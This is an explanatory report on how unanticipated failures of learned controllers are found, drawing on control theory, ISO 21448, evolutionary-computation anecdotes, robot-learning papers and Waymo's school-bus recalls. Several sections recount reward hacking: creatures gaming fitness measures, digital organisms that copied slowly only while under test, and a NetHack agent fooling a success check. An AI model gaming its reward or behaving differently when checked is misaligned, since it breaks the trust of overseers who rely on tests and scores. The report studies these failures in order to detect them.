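# Detection of unanticipated failures in learned control systems

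## What counts as an unanticipated failure of a learned controller?

A control system measures a process and acts on it to keep it behaving as the designers want. Thermostats, aircraft autopilots and driverless cars all contain one. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the rule that turns measurements into actions. In a learned controller, a training procedure fits that rule, and engineers choose the procedure and the score it optimizes. An unanticipated failure is one in which such a controller fails in a way that nobody had listed when it was tested.

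### The parts of a control loop

In a car's automatic emergency braking system, the *controller* is the program that reads the radar and camera and commands brake pressure. The *plant* is what the controller acts on, which here is the brakes, the tyres and the moving car. Each command slows the car, which changes the distance and closing speed that the sensors measure next, and the controller uses those measurements to choose its next command. This is a *closed loop*, and small errors can build up in it. If the controller brakes a tenth of a second late, it has to choose its next command at a shorter distance, perhaps shorter than any in its training data.

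A *policy* is the mapping from what the controller observes to what it does. A hand-written braking policy could be a single rule, such as braking fully when the distance to the object ahead divided by the closing speed is under 1.5 seconds. A fitted policy is often a neural network whose numerical weights a training procedure has adjusted until the behaviour scored well. Engineers call this score *reward* in reinforcement learning (trial and error) and *fitness* in simulated evolution, which keeps and varies the best candidates. An adaptive controller keeps adjusting its own numbers in service. The score is only a proxy for what the designers want, and it can be a poor one. If nothing but a collision reduces the reward, a policy that never lets the car move gets a perfect score.

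Training by trial and error causes more crashes than would be acceptable on a road, so much of it happens in a *simulator*, a program that computes how the plant and its surroundings would respond. A *run* is one complete episode, simulated or real. The *operating domain* is the range of conditions in which the controller is meant to work, such as paved roads, speeds below 80 km/h and no snow. The car industry calls this the "operational design domain", and the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2022), includes the state of the vehicle's own sensors and computers in it.

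A *failure criterion* is a written rule for deciding whether a run is a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) gives one for aircraft: two planes must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A computer can check this automatically on every run. A *failure class* is a set of failures that share a cause, so one repair should remove them all.

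### Why nobody can read the failures off a fitted policy

Suppose a programmer adds a line to the hand-written braking rule that tells the car to ignore radar returns from stationary objects when travelling above 80 km/h. Anyone who reads that line can predict that it will fail when a lorry is stopped on a motorway.

Even with hand-written code, reading can miss a failure. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to cut the descent engines at touchdown. Deploying the landing legs produced false signals in the touchdown sensors. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them, so checking the code against its requirements would have revealed nothing wrong. The software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

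A fitted policy has no line of code that shows how it will respond to a stopped lorry. Each weight contributes to the response in many situations, and none represents "stopped lorry". Analysts can prove some properties of small neural networks from the weights, but Corso and colleagues judged in 2020 that networks with millions or billions of weights were generally too large for this and needed to be tested as black boxes. Even when a proof is feasible, it only settles whether one stated property holds, and analysts still have to work out which properties to state.

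Failures depend on the whole control loop, not only on the policy. Whether late braking ends in a collision, for example, depends on the tyres, the road and the car behind. Even if the surroundings could do only five things at each decision, a ten-second run with ten decisions a second could unfold in nearly $10^{70}$ ways.

### A new scenario, or a new kind of harm

The word "unanticipated" covers two situations, which can be distinguished precisely using the notation of Corso and colleagues. Let $x$ be the sequence of disturbances in a run (what the other cars do, the rain, the sensor noise), let $f(x)$ be the resulting course of events, and let $\psi$ be the safety property that every run should satisfy. A failure is an $x$ for which $f(x) \notin \psi$.

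In a *new scenario*, $\psi$ exists but nobody had thought of that $x$. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi following a long bus with a pivot in the middle. The tracking software followed the front half of the bus and discarded the back half, and the car drove into the back. Testers already knew that a collision is a failure, and any simulator with a collision check would have flagged the run if anyone had simulated it.

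In a *new kind of harm*, $\psi$ itself is missing. The same paper describes robotaxis in San Francisco that met a situation they could not handle, stopped where they were to avoid a crash, and so obstructed fire crews on their way to emergencies. A collision check passes such a run, however many times a tester simulates it. The field's vocabulary even counts the stop as a success, since ISO defines a "minimal risk condition" as the state a vehicle enters to reduce risk when it cannot complete a trip.

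A kind of harm is new relative to the criteria actually in use, and it stops being new once someone writes a criterion for it. Injury to people was always on the list, and people may die when a fire engine comes late, so the existing wording already covered this harm. Koopman and Widen claim only that existing safety terms did not primarily contemplate this type of loss, and they note that nobody had definitively shown that any of the incidents hurt a person. But detection requires a criterion that a test can apply to a run, and a simulator can't evaluate one as broad as "no one comes to harm anywhere as a result".

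Researchers who study accidents in organisations draw a similar distinction between situational surprise, which fits existing beliefs about how things work, and fundamental surprise, which refutes them. Wears and Webb, in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, apply it to a hospital whose computers went down for 67 hours. A broken network component started the outage, and the hospital had been through something similar 13 years earlier. Staff then found that an abandoned project had changed the permissions on the start-up files, so nobody in the department could restart its system. Managers outside the department continued to treat the outage as a hardware fault. The parallel is close but not exact, because a failure can astonish the controller's designers and still break an ordinary collision rule.

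*Rethinking Resilience Analytics* (Eisenberg, Seager and Alderson, 2019) argues that a learned model can adjust by itself to situational surprise, because the surprise arrives as data of a kind the model already takes in. After a fundamental surprise, a person has to change the model. The argument is conceptual and concerns infrastructure, with no experiments on controllers, but it seems right for a policy trained on a fixed reward. If blocked fire engines do not affect the reward, more training will not teach the policy to avoid blocking them.

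### How engineers list failures in advance

The traditional method is *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA). Analysts divide the system into components, ask how each could fail, and trace the consequences. For the braking system, they would list failures such as a dead radar, a stuck valve, or a severed cable. This works well for parts that break. A neural network does not break in that sense, so its entry tends to be something like "commands the wrong brake pressure", which is accurate but too general to be much help.

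Leveson and Thomas object more broadly that accidents also happen when every component meets its requirements but the components interact unsafely. The Mars lander is one of their examples. Their alternative, *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), is based on the control loop and has four steps. First, stakeholders name the losses they want to prevent, and analysts use these to identify hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. Second, the analysts draw the system as a set of control loops. Third, they look for contexts in which each command would be unsafe. Fourth, they work out how each unsafe command could occur.

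The third step is the inventive one. A command can be unsafe in four ways, which the handbook illustrates with the automatic brake of an aircraft:

- The brake command is absent during the landing roll.
- It arrives during a normal take-off.
- It comes too late after touchdown.
- It stops before the aircraft is down to taxiing speed.

An analyst can do all of this without looking inside the controller, so it is as easy for a learned policy as for a hand-written one. The fourth step is harder for a learned policy, because the reason for an unsafe command may lie in weights that nobody can interpret.

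According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA found everything the older methods found in every comparison made, plus many more scenarios, at lower cost. They advocate the method, and they support this claim only by pointing to its own workshops, without giving figures. STPA plausibly finds more new scenarios than FMEA does. It may not find new kinds of harm, though, because analysts list the losses first and trace everything later back to them. The handbook allows any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable, so a fire chief who took part in 2020 might have added "delays an emergency crew", but the method relies on someone inviting such stakeholders.

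### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, published in June 2022, is a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise even when every part is working correctly. ISO calls this subject the safety of the intended functionality. An older companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems and assumes that a car working as intended is safe. ISO 21448 drops that assumption, and its introduction singles out machine learning as an area where such hazards arise.

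Such a hazard comes from either a gap in the specification (an uncommon road sign that nobody included) or a limit on what the system can do. The gap or limit has no effect until a *triggering condition* activates it. In ISO's example, a car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

The standard sorts scenarios in the operating domain into four areas. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists them by number. The braking examples in the table are illustrative.

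| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car ahead slows in daylight, and the controller brakes in time | Area 2: low sun delays detection, and the engineers know it |
| Unknown | Area 4: a camel on the road, which nobody tested and the controller would handle | Area 3: a sign on one particular bend that sets off the brakes, and nobody has driven there yet |

The aim is to shrink both areas of hazardous scenarios, the known and the unknown. Testers find an unknown hazardous scenario, which makes it known, and engineers then change the system until the scenario is no longer hazardous. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a recent example of this cycle. Software generates room layouts for a navigation system in simulation, flags any layout in which the system violates a safety boundary, and sends it to engineers so they can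 fix the system.

In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, and that risk also depends on their severity and frequency. Under the standard, engineers evaluate known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to argue that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) work through the standard's example for emergency braking, where the hazardous behaviour is braking without cause. Its rate must not exceed the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The benchmark is the distance all vehicles travel in a year divided by the number of such collisions, and test drivers then drive far enough to show that the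 system meets it.

The procedure's great merit is that it needs no list of scenarios. However, engineers must specify which behaviour to count and repeat the calculation for each hazardous behaviour they have identified. "Unknown" in ISO 21448 thus mostly means a new scenario. Similarly, the room layouts of 2026 were unknown, although the safety boundary was known. The standard does provide for new hazards. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that it requires a plan for field monitoring before release and a reassessment of the risk if unidentified hazards surface later.

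Koopman and Widen doubt that the approach suffices even for new scenarios. It depends on developers finding and fixing enough of them before release, which may be impossible if the remaining risk is spread across a very large number of very rare hazards.

### Ad hoc discovery and systematic detection

*Ad hoc discovery* means finding a failure because somebody happened to notice something odd, when no procedure would have found it anyway. For example, an engineer might notice that her car always brakes at the same billboard on her drive home. This would not be ad hoc discovery if her company were already scanning its fleet's logs for hard braking with nothing ahead, because the scan would have found the failure even if she had taken another route.

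*Systematic detection* is a repeatable procedure with a stated scope, a way to recognise failure and a measured miss rate. This report uses the same five conditions, listed below, to compare methods as different as crash simulation and the review of a software agent's logs. The conditions were written for this report, not taken from a standard.

1. The scope is in writing: which version of the policy, which part of the operating domain, which sorts of failure.
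2. There is a way to recognise a failure when one occurs, either a criterion that a computer can apply or people with instructions for judging. A million simulated kilometres detect nothing if nobody examines the runs. New kinds of harm make this condition the hardest to meet.
3. Another team that follows the same procedure finds largely the same failure classes.
4. Someone has measured how much the procedure misses, for instance by planting known failures. A log scan that recovers 18 of 20 planted failures has a miss rate of 10 per cent for failures like the planted ones, and an unknown rate for any other sort.
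5. The team repeats the procedure after every change to the controller. Retraining on pictures of the billboard alters weights that also serve in other scenes, so last month's clean result describes a policy that is no longer on the road.

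## How did designers discover failures they had not foreseen?

People discovered most of the unanticipated failures on record ad hoc, when somebody saw a machine oscillate or a score that looked too good and investigated. For each case, it helps to know what the designers had missed, what revealed the failure, and how long it took to explain, which was about twenty years in the slowest case.

### The MIT rule

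Designers took longest to discover failures in adaptive controllers, which suit plants that change as they run, such as an aircraft that responds differently to the same control movement at different speeds. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, reviews several adaptive methods that failed, usually by becoming unstable without warning, for reasons that were not immediately apparent. He thinks practitioners had good reason to distrust these methods, and that theorists needed to explain the failures before anyone could rely on the technology.

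The oldest method he covers is the MIT rule, from around 1960. Suppose engineers know how quickly a plant responds but not how strongly. They write a *reference model*, which calculates the output $y_m$ they would like for each command, and compare it with the actual output $y$. The controller multiplies every command by a gain $\theta$ and keeps adjusting that gain:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -g\,(y - y_m)\,y_m$$

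The constant $g$ sets the speed of adaptation. If the output overshoots a positive target, the gain falls. This is gradient descent on the squared error, the same basic idea engineers use to train neural networks today.

The rule worked in some conditions and went unstable in others, and Anderson calls its failure unpredictable. The mechanism is fairly easy to follow if the gain changes slowly and the command is a sine wave, because the two outputs are then sine waves as well. A real plant usually lags a little further behind the command than its model does, since the model leaves out things like sluggish valves and sensors. Call this extra lag $\varphi$. Over a full cycle the product $y\,y_m$ averages out to something proportional to $\theta\cos\varphi$, so on average

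$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \approx -A\,\theta\cos\varphi + B$$

with $A$ and $B$ positive. While $\varphi$ is below 90 degrees, the gain settles. Above 90 degrees the cosine is negative and the gain grows exponentially. The extra lag usually increases with frequency, so the same controller can behave well under slow commands and run away under quick ones. Engineers who had tried only slow commands would have had no hint of this.

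Anderson dates the explanation to the 1980s, but *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) says that engineers "soon realized" the rule could cause instability, especially with enough phase lag, and that from 1963 onwards several of them published replacements with a mathematical guarantee of stability. Both accounts can be right, because engineers noticed the problem and designed around it within a few years but took about two decades to work out exactly when the original rule fails.

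### Bursting

Anderson also explains *bursting*, in which an adaptive loop runs well for a long time, oscillates violently, recovers by itself, and later oscillates again. The controllers involved contain an *identifier*, a program that estimates the plant's properties from its inputs and outputs. The controller then calculates its actions as if the estimates were correct.

An oven makes a convenient example (the numbers are illustrative). Let $y$ be its temperature above that of the room and $u$ the heater power:

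$$y_{t+1} = (1-c)\,y_t + b\,u_t$$

Here $c$ is the share of its heat that the oven loses in each time step, and $b$ is how much one unit of power warms it. If the power $u$ stays constant, the temperature $y$ settles at $(b/c)\,u$. After that, we can determine only the ratio $b/c$ from the measurements. If the true values are $b = c = 0.5$, the estimates $b = c = 0.2$ fit those measurements just as well.

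Suppose the controller always picks the power that should bring the oven to its target in one step, and that both estimates equal some number $a$. The oven then holds its target exactly, whatever $a$ is, so the thermometer shows nothing wrong. What $a$ does change is the response to a disturbance. Each step multiplies any deviation from the target by

$$1 - \frac{1}{2a}$$

With the correct value, $a = 0.5$, the multiplier is zero and any deviation disappears in one step. But measurement noise keeps shifting the estimates, and the data don't correct them as long as their ratio is right. Once $a$ drifts below 0.25, the multiplier falls below $-1$ and the loop becomes unstable. At $a = 0.2$, the multiplier is $-1.5$, so an oven one degree too hot is 1.5 degrees too cold a step later and 2.25 degrees too hot the step after that.

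These swings also end the burst. Power and temperature now vary a great deal, so the identifier can estimate $b$ and $c$ separately again. The estimates return to about 0.5 and the oven settles. The input then becomes constant, and the drift starts over.

The designers had not realized that good control removes the information the identifier needs. The output stays on target until the burst begins, so it gives no warning, and the controller may be working perfectly again by the time an engineer arrives. A plot of the two estimates would show the drift, but someone would have to think of looking at them. Designers who know about the problem can add some variation to the input, or stop the adaptation when the input carries too little information.

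### The Rohrs dispute

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive algorithms were stable. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) challenged an assumption that all these proofs shared, which was that the designer knew the plant's relative degree. This number determines how far the plant's output lags at high frequencies. Nobody really knows it for a physical plant, because the model always leaves out some fast behaviour that adds lag.

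Their argument turns on the way these algorithms adjust a gain, which is to multiply the error by another signal from the loop and add up the result over time. If both signals contain a sine wave of the same frequency, the product doesn't average to zero, and the gain drifts:

$$k(t) = k_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,e_0\,w_0\,t\cos\varphi + \dots$$

where $e_0$ and $w_0$ are the amplitudes of the two sine waves and $\varphi$ is the phase between them. A persistent disturbance, such as mains hum, puts the same frequency into both. The gain drifts until the loop reacts so strongly that the unmodelled behaviour makes it unstable.

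Rohrs and colleagues simulated an adaptive controller on a simple plant with some extra fast dynamics. In one run, the command was constant and a modest sine wave disturbed the output. The output appeared to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but one of the controller's gains kept drifting until the loop broke down. The time to breakdown is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so a disturbance half as large takes four times as long to cause it. The controller will therefore pass a test of any fixed length if the disturbance is small enough.

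Rohrs and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". Anderson says their example "attempted to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms", and he groups it with the failures that have an explanation and a remedy. The simulations give his view some support. In the most dramatic one, the command contains a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, chosen because the loop's lag reaches 180 degrees at that frequency. The reference model passes less than a fifth of such a signal, so a designer who had chosen that model would have little reason to send one. Rohrs and colleagues accept that limiting the commands would solve this part of the problem. In the runs with a constant command, the gains can drift for much the same reason as the oven's estimates. A more varied command, at frequencies where the plant model is accurate, would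 greatly reduce this drift.

The disturbances are harder to dismiss, because designers can't choose them and many plants always run at a constant setting. The paper seems right about the algorithms that existed in 1983, but it does not show that every possible adaptive controller has the flaw.

Simulations in 1980 showed that the algorithms were sensitive to disturbances, and an explanation of the mechanism followed within three years, which was quick for the field. The simulations as first presented contained errors that needed correcting, found by two colleagues who are thanked in the acknowledgements.

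### Creatures that were supposed to jump

Researchers who evolve controllers in simulation often have only a score and a video to examine, without the equations that control theorists had. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for surprising stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. Many concern *specification gaming*, or reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

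Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. A creature's fitness was the greatest height that its centre of gravity reached during the run. Most of the results were reasonable creatures, about 15 cm tall, that jumped about 7 cm. Occasionally, evolution produced a tall, motionless tower whose centre of gravity was high from the start.

Krcah changed the measure to how far from the ground the block that started lowest got, so a tower that stood still would score nothing. Some of the next creatures were again extremely tall, and their jumps scored nearly ten times better than before. Krcah could not tell why from the scores, but when he watched the creatures, he saw a long pole with a few heavy blocks on top. It scored well without jumping, by kicking its foot off the ground and falling head first, so that the foot swung up into the air as the body turned over.

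Karl Sims had met a very similar problem in 1994. He rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and tall rigid bodies evolved that simply fell over. He fixed this by letting each body topple and come to rest before scoring began. All these exploits use a body's height at the start of a run, so they arguably belong to one failure class. Krcah's new measure blocked one way of scoring from that height. Sims's change removed the stored energy, so it would probably have stopped the pole too. In robotaxi recalls, too, failures have recurred after repairs.

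### Scores that were too good, and other clues

In 1997 Robert Feldt set out to evolve software that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software varies the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected this to be hard, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He checked the evolutionary algorithm, found no bug, and turned to the physics simulator. Some controllers applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero. In the simulation, the aircraft then stopped without any stress on the hook, the cable or the pilot.

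Feldt had a criterion for excessive force, and a real landing of this kind would have violated it badly, but the calculation that fed the criterion was wrong. He found the error only because he had a firm idea of how difficult the task should be. If he had thought it was easy, he might have accepted the scores.

Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, cope with high mutation rates. To prevent the organisms from evolving faster copying, he paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise, which alerted Ofria to a problem. He eventually realised that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Mutants that stopped copying whenever they received those inputs passed the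 test, and then copied quickly everywhere else.

He made the test inputs random, like those in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise because some organisms had evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then use the task outside it. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the live population, rather than in a separate test, and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

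Other stories in the collection turn on stranger clues:

| Experiment | What evolved | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated robot arm reaches for a target (Moriarty and Miikkulainen, 1996) | The arm whipped its elbow round so that inertia turned the whole robot, because a change to the simulator had disabled the main motor | Evolution took five times as long as before |
| Simulated agents learn which food is poisonous | Networks that ignored the food and alternated between eating and refusing, which matched the fixed order of the items | The networks scored well with almost no connections |
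| A program plays the video game Q\*bert | A sequence of moves that set off an unknown bug and a flood of points | The best score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million |
| A chip tells two signal frequencies apart (Thompson) | A circuit that depended on components outside the main circuit, and on the laboratory's temperature | Performance fell when Thompson switched those components off |

The robot arm is unusual because it reached its target. Anyone who checked only the final success rate would have passed both the arm and the faulty simulator.

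### What the collections leave out

In *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel published in August 2026, Dharna, Lu and colleagues tell 26 stories from across machine learning, 16 of them new, and they have opened a public repository for more. Several are about physical machines. In the most serious of these, researchers trained a controller to shape the plasma inside a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, by driving its magnetic coils. The controller held the plasma steady for two seconds, which the plasma physicists had thought impossible. But it used coils that had a different purpose, which put a heavy mechanical strain on the machine, and the reward did not account for strain. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, so the team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it. The failure was explained with hardly any delay because people who knew what the coils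 were for examined the result.

The hide-and-seek experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe follows the same course as Krcah's. Two teams of simulated agents played in an unbounded space, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the space and penalised agents for leaving it. Later the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, because the physics engine let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders found an angle at which they could force a ramp out through the wall.

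A better training method can also expose an existing flaw. One team trained agents on a task in the dungeon game *NetHack* in which the player has to find a character called the Oracle. Its agent succeeded 40 per cent of the time, far more often than agents trained with earlier methods. When the researchers looked at the runs, they saw that the agent stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters appear as random creatures. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the game's success check accepted it. No earlier agent had found this exploit, so the absence of such failures in weaker agents had been little evidence that the check worked.

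Neither collection can be used to estimate how often failures occur. The 2018 collection includes only failures that someone noticed, remembered and could make into a good enough story to be among the 32 selected from 90. Lehman and colleagues say that most such results are never published, because researchers regard them as a nuisance and fix the bug. The 2026 collection deliberately consists largely of ad hoc discoveries, since it mostly excludes behaviour found in tests designed to provoke it. It is also unknown how many experiments produced no surprises, or produced surprises that nobody noticed.

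Designers seem to have missed many failures, because the clues they noticed tended to be obvious, such as a tenfold jump in the score, a perfect result on the first day, or a body that fell over on video. No one would have reported an exploit that raised a score by 5 per cent and looked normal. The collections of anecdotes are good evidence that such failures occur in many kinds of system, but because they leave out subtle cases, they don't reliably show which kinds are the most common.

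### Recent cases from trained robots

Two papers from late 2026 partly make up for this by reporting failures that looked ordinary or even good in the logs. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid to walk on rough ground without a penalty on waist movement that the standard settings for another robot had included. The waist stayed at its 45-degree limit on every step. Yet every logged statistic was better than for the corrected policy, with a reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and a fall rate of 2.8 per cent against 5.3. The fault was visible only in the waist angle.

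Bora found another fault in the training schedule. The robot was learning to lift one leg, and the schedule made the exercise harder whenever the average error across its joints was below 0.25 radians. The lifting hip missed its target by about 1 radian, but averaging over all the joints and the whole movement reduced the logged error to 0.07 radians or less. The schedule therefore raised the difficulty seven times, as fast as its settings allowed, while the robot kept both feet on the floor. A check that has never blocked an increase should raise suspicion, but designers will notice this only if they count how often it blocks one.

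Bora's safety test, which involved pushing a batch of robots and counting how many fell, was itself flawed. All the robots had started together, so every push arrived at the same point in their stride. From one side, a push of 0.5 m/s knocked over 88 per cent of them, while a push of 2.0 m/s knocked over only 50 per cent. This implausible result revealed the problem. With random timing, the share of walking robots that fell rose steadily from 3 per cent at the weakest push to 47 per cent at the strongest. If the original pushes had landed at another point in the stride, the figures might have looked plausible and still been wrong, and testing more robots would not have helped.

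*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) studied a neural network that stands in for a physics simulator when engineers train a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. Singh rebuilt the network, trained walking policies inside it and ran them in a conventional physics simulation. At most 0.2 per cent of runs inside the rebuilt networks ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 runs in the physics simulation. The difference arose because the networks had learned from 10,000 rows of recorded data that contained no falls.

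The scoring was also misleading. Singh had deliberately damaged some copies of the original network to see how far it could be compressed, and the policies trained in the two worst copies never fell over because they never moved. The training code's own reward ranked these copies third and fourth out of nine. Singh then wrote a new score, on which standing still earns 0.069 and the original developers' policy earns 0.942. Singh also ran the developers' released network through separately written code and discovered that their evaluation code fed each command to the network one time step late. Singh believes that no internal consistency check would have revealed this error. The paper lists nine claims that Singh had to withdraw after later checks. Few authors publish such a list, so readers rarely see errors of this kind. All of these findings come from one simulated robot with one gait.

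Shortcuts of this kind can carry over from simulation to hardware. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) describes a robot arm meant to pick up a can and place it beside a pot. In simulation, some policies shoved the pot towards the can instead. The researchers took the policies most prone to this from three training methods and ran each 25 times on a real arm. The policies shoved the pot in five runs for one method, one run for another and none for the third. With so few runs, the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

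Policies that control robot arms from camera images and a written instruction had reached success rates of about 95 per cent on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks. Those scores gave no sign of a problem, but *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that success fell below 30 per cent when researchers deliberately made modest changes to things like the camera position or the arm's starting pose. Changes to the instruction made little difference, and further experiments showed that the policies tended to ignore it. *RageVLA* (2026) reports that the weakness persists in a related test, LIBERO-PRO, where four well-known models score zero on almost every part that moves the objects or changes the task, and the best model on the leaderboard averages 0.11 out of 1. The original tasks had hidden this weakness because the layout in testing was so close to the one in training that a policy could succeed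 by repeating memorised movements.

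## What happened when robotaxi failures were fixed one at a time?

Krcah and Sims each changed a fitness measure and watched what evolved next. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has gone through similar rounds of repair with cars on public roads, and regulators keep dated records of them. It filed five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. In two cases, one involving stopped school buses and the other freeway work zones, Waymo's cars made the same visible mistake again after a repair.

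| Recall filed | Cars | What the cars did | State of the repair at filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | New software in every car |
| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway work zones | New software on its way to the cars |
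| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove into closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | New software already in use |

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect reports it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo owns its cars and updates their software itself, so its recalls often report a repair it has already made. In May 2025, for instance, Waymo submitted *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) about software released before 7 November 2024. Waymo writes these reports, so the causes they give are its own account.

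NHTSA also investigated Waymo for 14 months, covering 22 incidents, 17 of them collisions. It closed the investigation in July 2025 and found no systemic safety violations, according to *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell. The following month, Waymo released software with a new fault.

### A courtesy feature and a new way of predicting

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why its cars sometimes did not. The software already had features to keep a car from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated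 that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, so these features made it drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The courtesy feature had been on the road before without causing this fault, and engineers have good reason to want better predictions. The fault appeared only when the feature ran with the new prediction method. Leveson and Thomas say that a component-by-component analysis misses this kind of accident. The new method might even have scored better on a test that compared predicted with actual movements of other vehicles, because the test would not have covered what the car did next.

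Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's field monitoring, which reviews what the cars do in service, detected the event, but nobody recognised it as the first known case of the fault until later. In October, engineers analysed why cars were passing stopped buses more often and found the mechanism.

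People outside the company had also noticed the problem. A video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, and NHTSA then opened an investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software gives staying stopped for a bus with active signals priority over moving out of the way. Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall on 2 December, after every affected car had received the update.

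Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last car's update. For this one fault, field monitoring came close to systematic detection, because Waymo had people following the trend and a criterion it could apply to driving records. But Waymo's reference to "increased rates" suggests that its cars had occasionally passed stopped buses before the August release, which the new prediction method can't have caused. The hotfix also improved behaviour around school buses in other ways, which Waymo did not describe.

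### School buses after the repair

In a letter to Waymo on 20 November 2025, Austin's school district listed 19 times since the start of the school year that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses (Austin ISD, 2025). Five came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school.

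These five violations do not prove that the repair failed. Waymo began installing it on 5 November and took twelve days to update every car, so a car that passed a bus on, say, 10 November may still have had the old software. The district learned of three more violations between 18 and 20 November, but they may have happened earlier.

Waymo's own count was lower, at 12 citations that it connected with the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The two figures are compatible, since a bus camera can record a violation that never leads to a citation, and Waymo left out citations that it attributed to other causes. Matching the district's recordings one by one against Waymo's field monitoring would show how many violations the monitoring missed, but the recall report does not include this comparison.

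The clearest evidence of a second cause comes from an event on 12 January 2026, almost two months after the repair. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out was picking up students on a street with two lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

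The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the fleet's cars from a distance. The agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Four human drivers had already passed the bus, and another followed the Waymo car, but nobody was hit.

The November repair could not have prevented this failure. It changed which of two aims takes precedence once the software has recognised a bus with active signals, but here the software accepted a wrong answer about whether the signals were active. In both cases the car stopped, or nearly stopped, and then drove past a loading bus, so a camera on the bus would record the same violation. The two failures still belong to separate classes under this report's definition, because repairing one does not repair the other.

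A wrong answer of this kind could also weaken field monitoring. If the monitoring software relies on the agent's reply, it will log the manoeuvre as legal. Waymo may well have a better check, such as a later review of the video, but it has not described one in these documents. A bus camera records the scene independently of the car and its remote agent.

The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause when it issued its preliminary report in March 2026. It mentioned another event two days after the first, involving a bus on a special-needs route, but did not explain it.

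### What NHTSA's new query adds

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo cars to investigate whether a recall had solved the problem. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents, but has not reached a finding. Bot Mutiny notes that the total number of incidents is not public.

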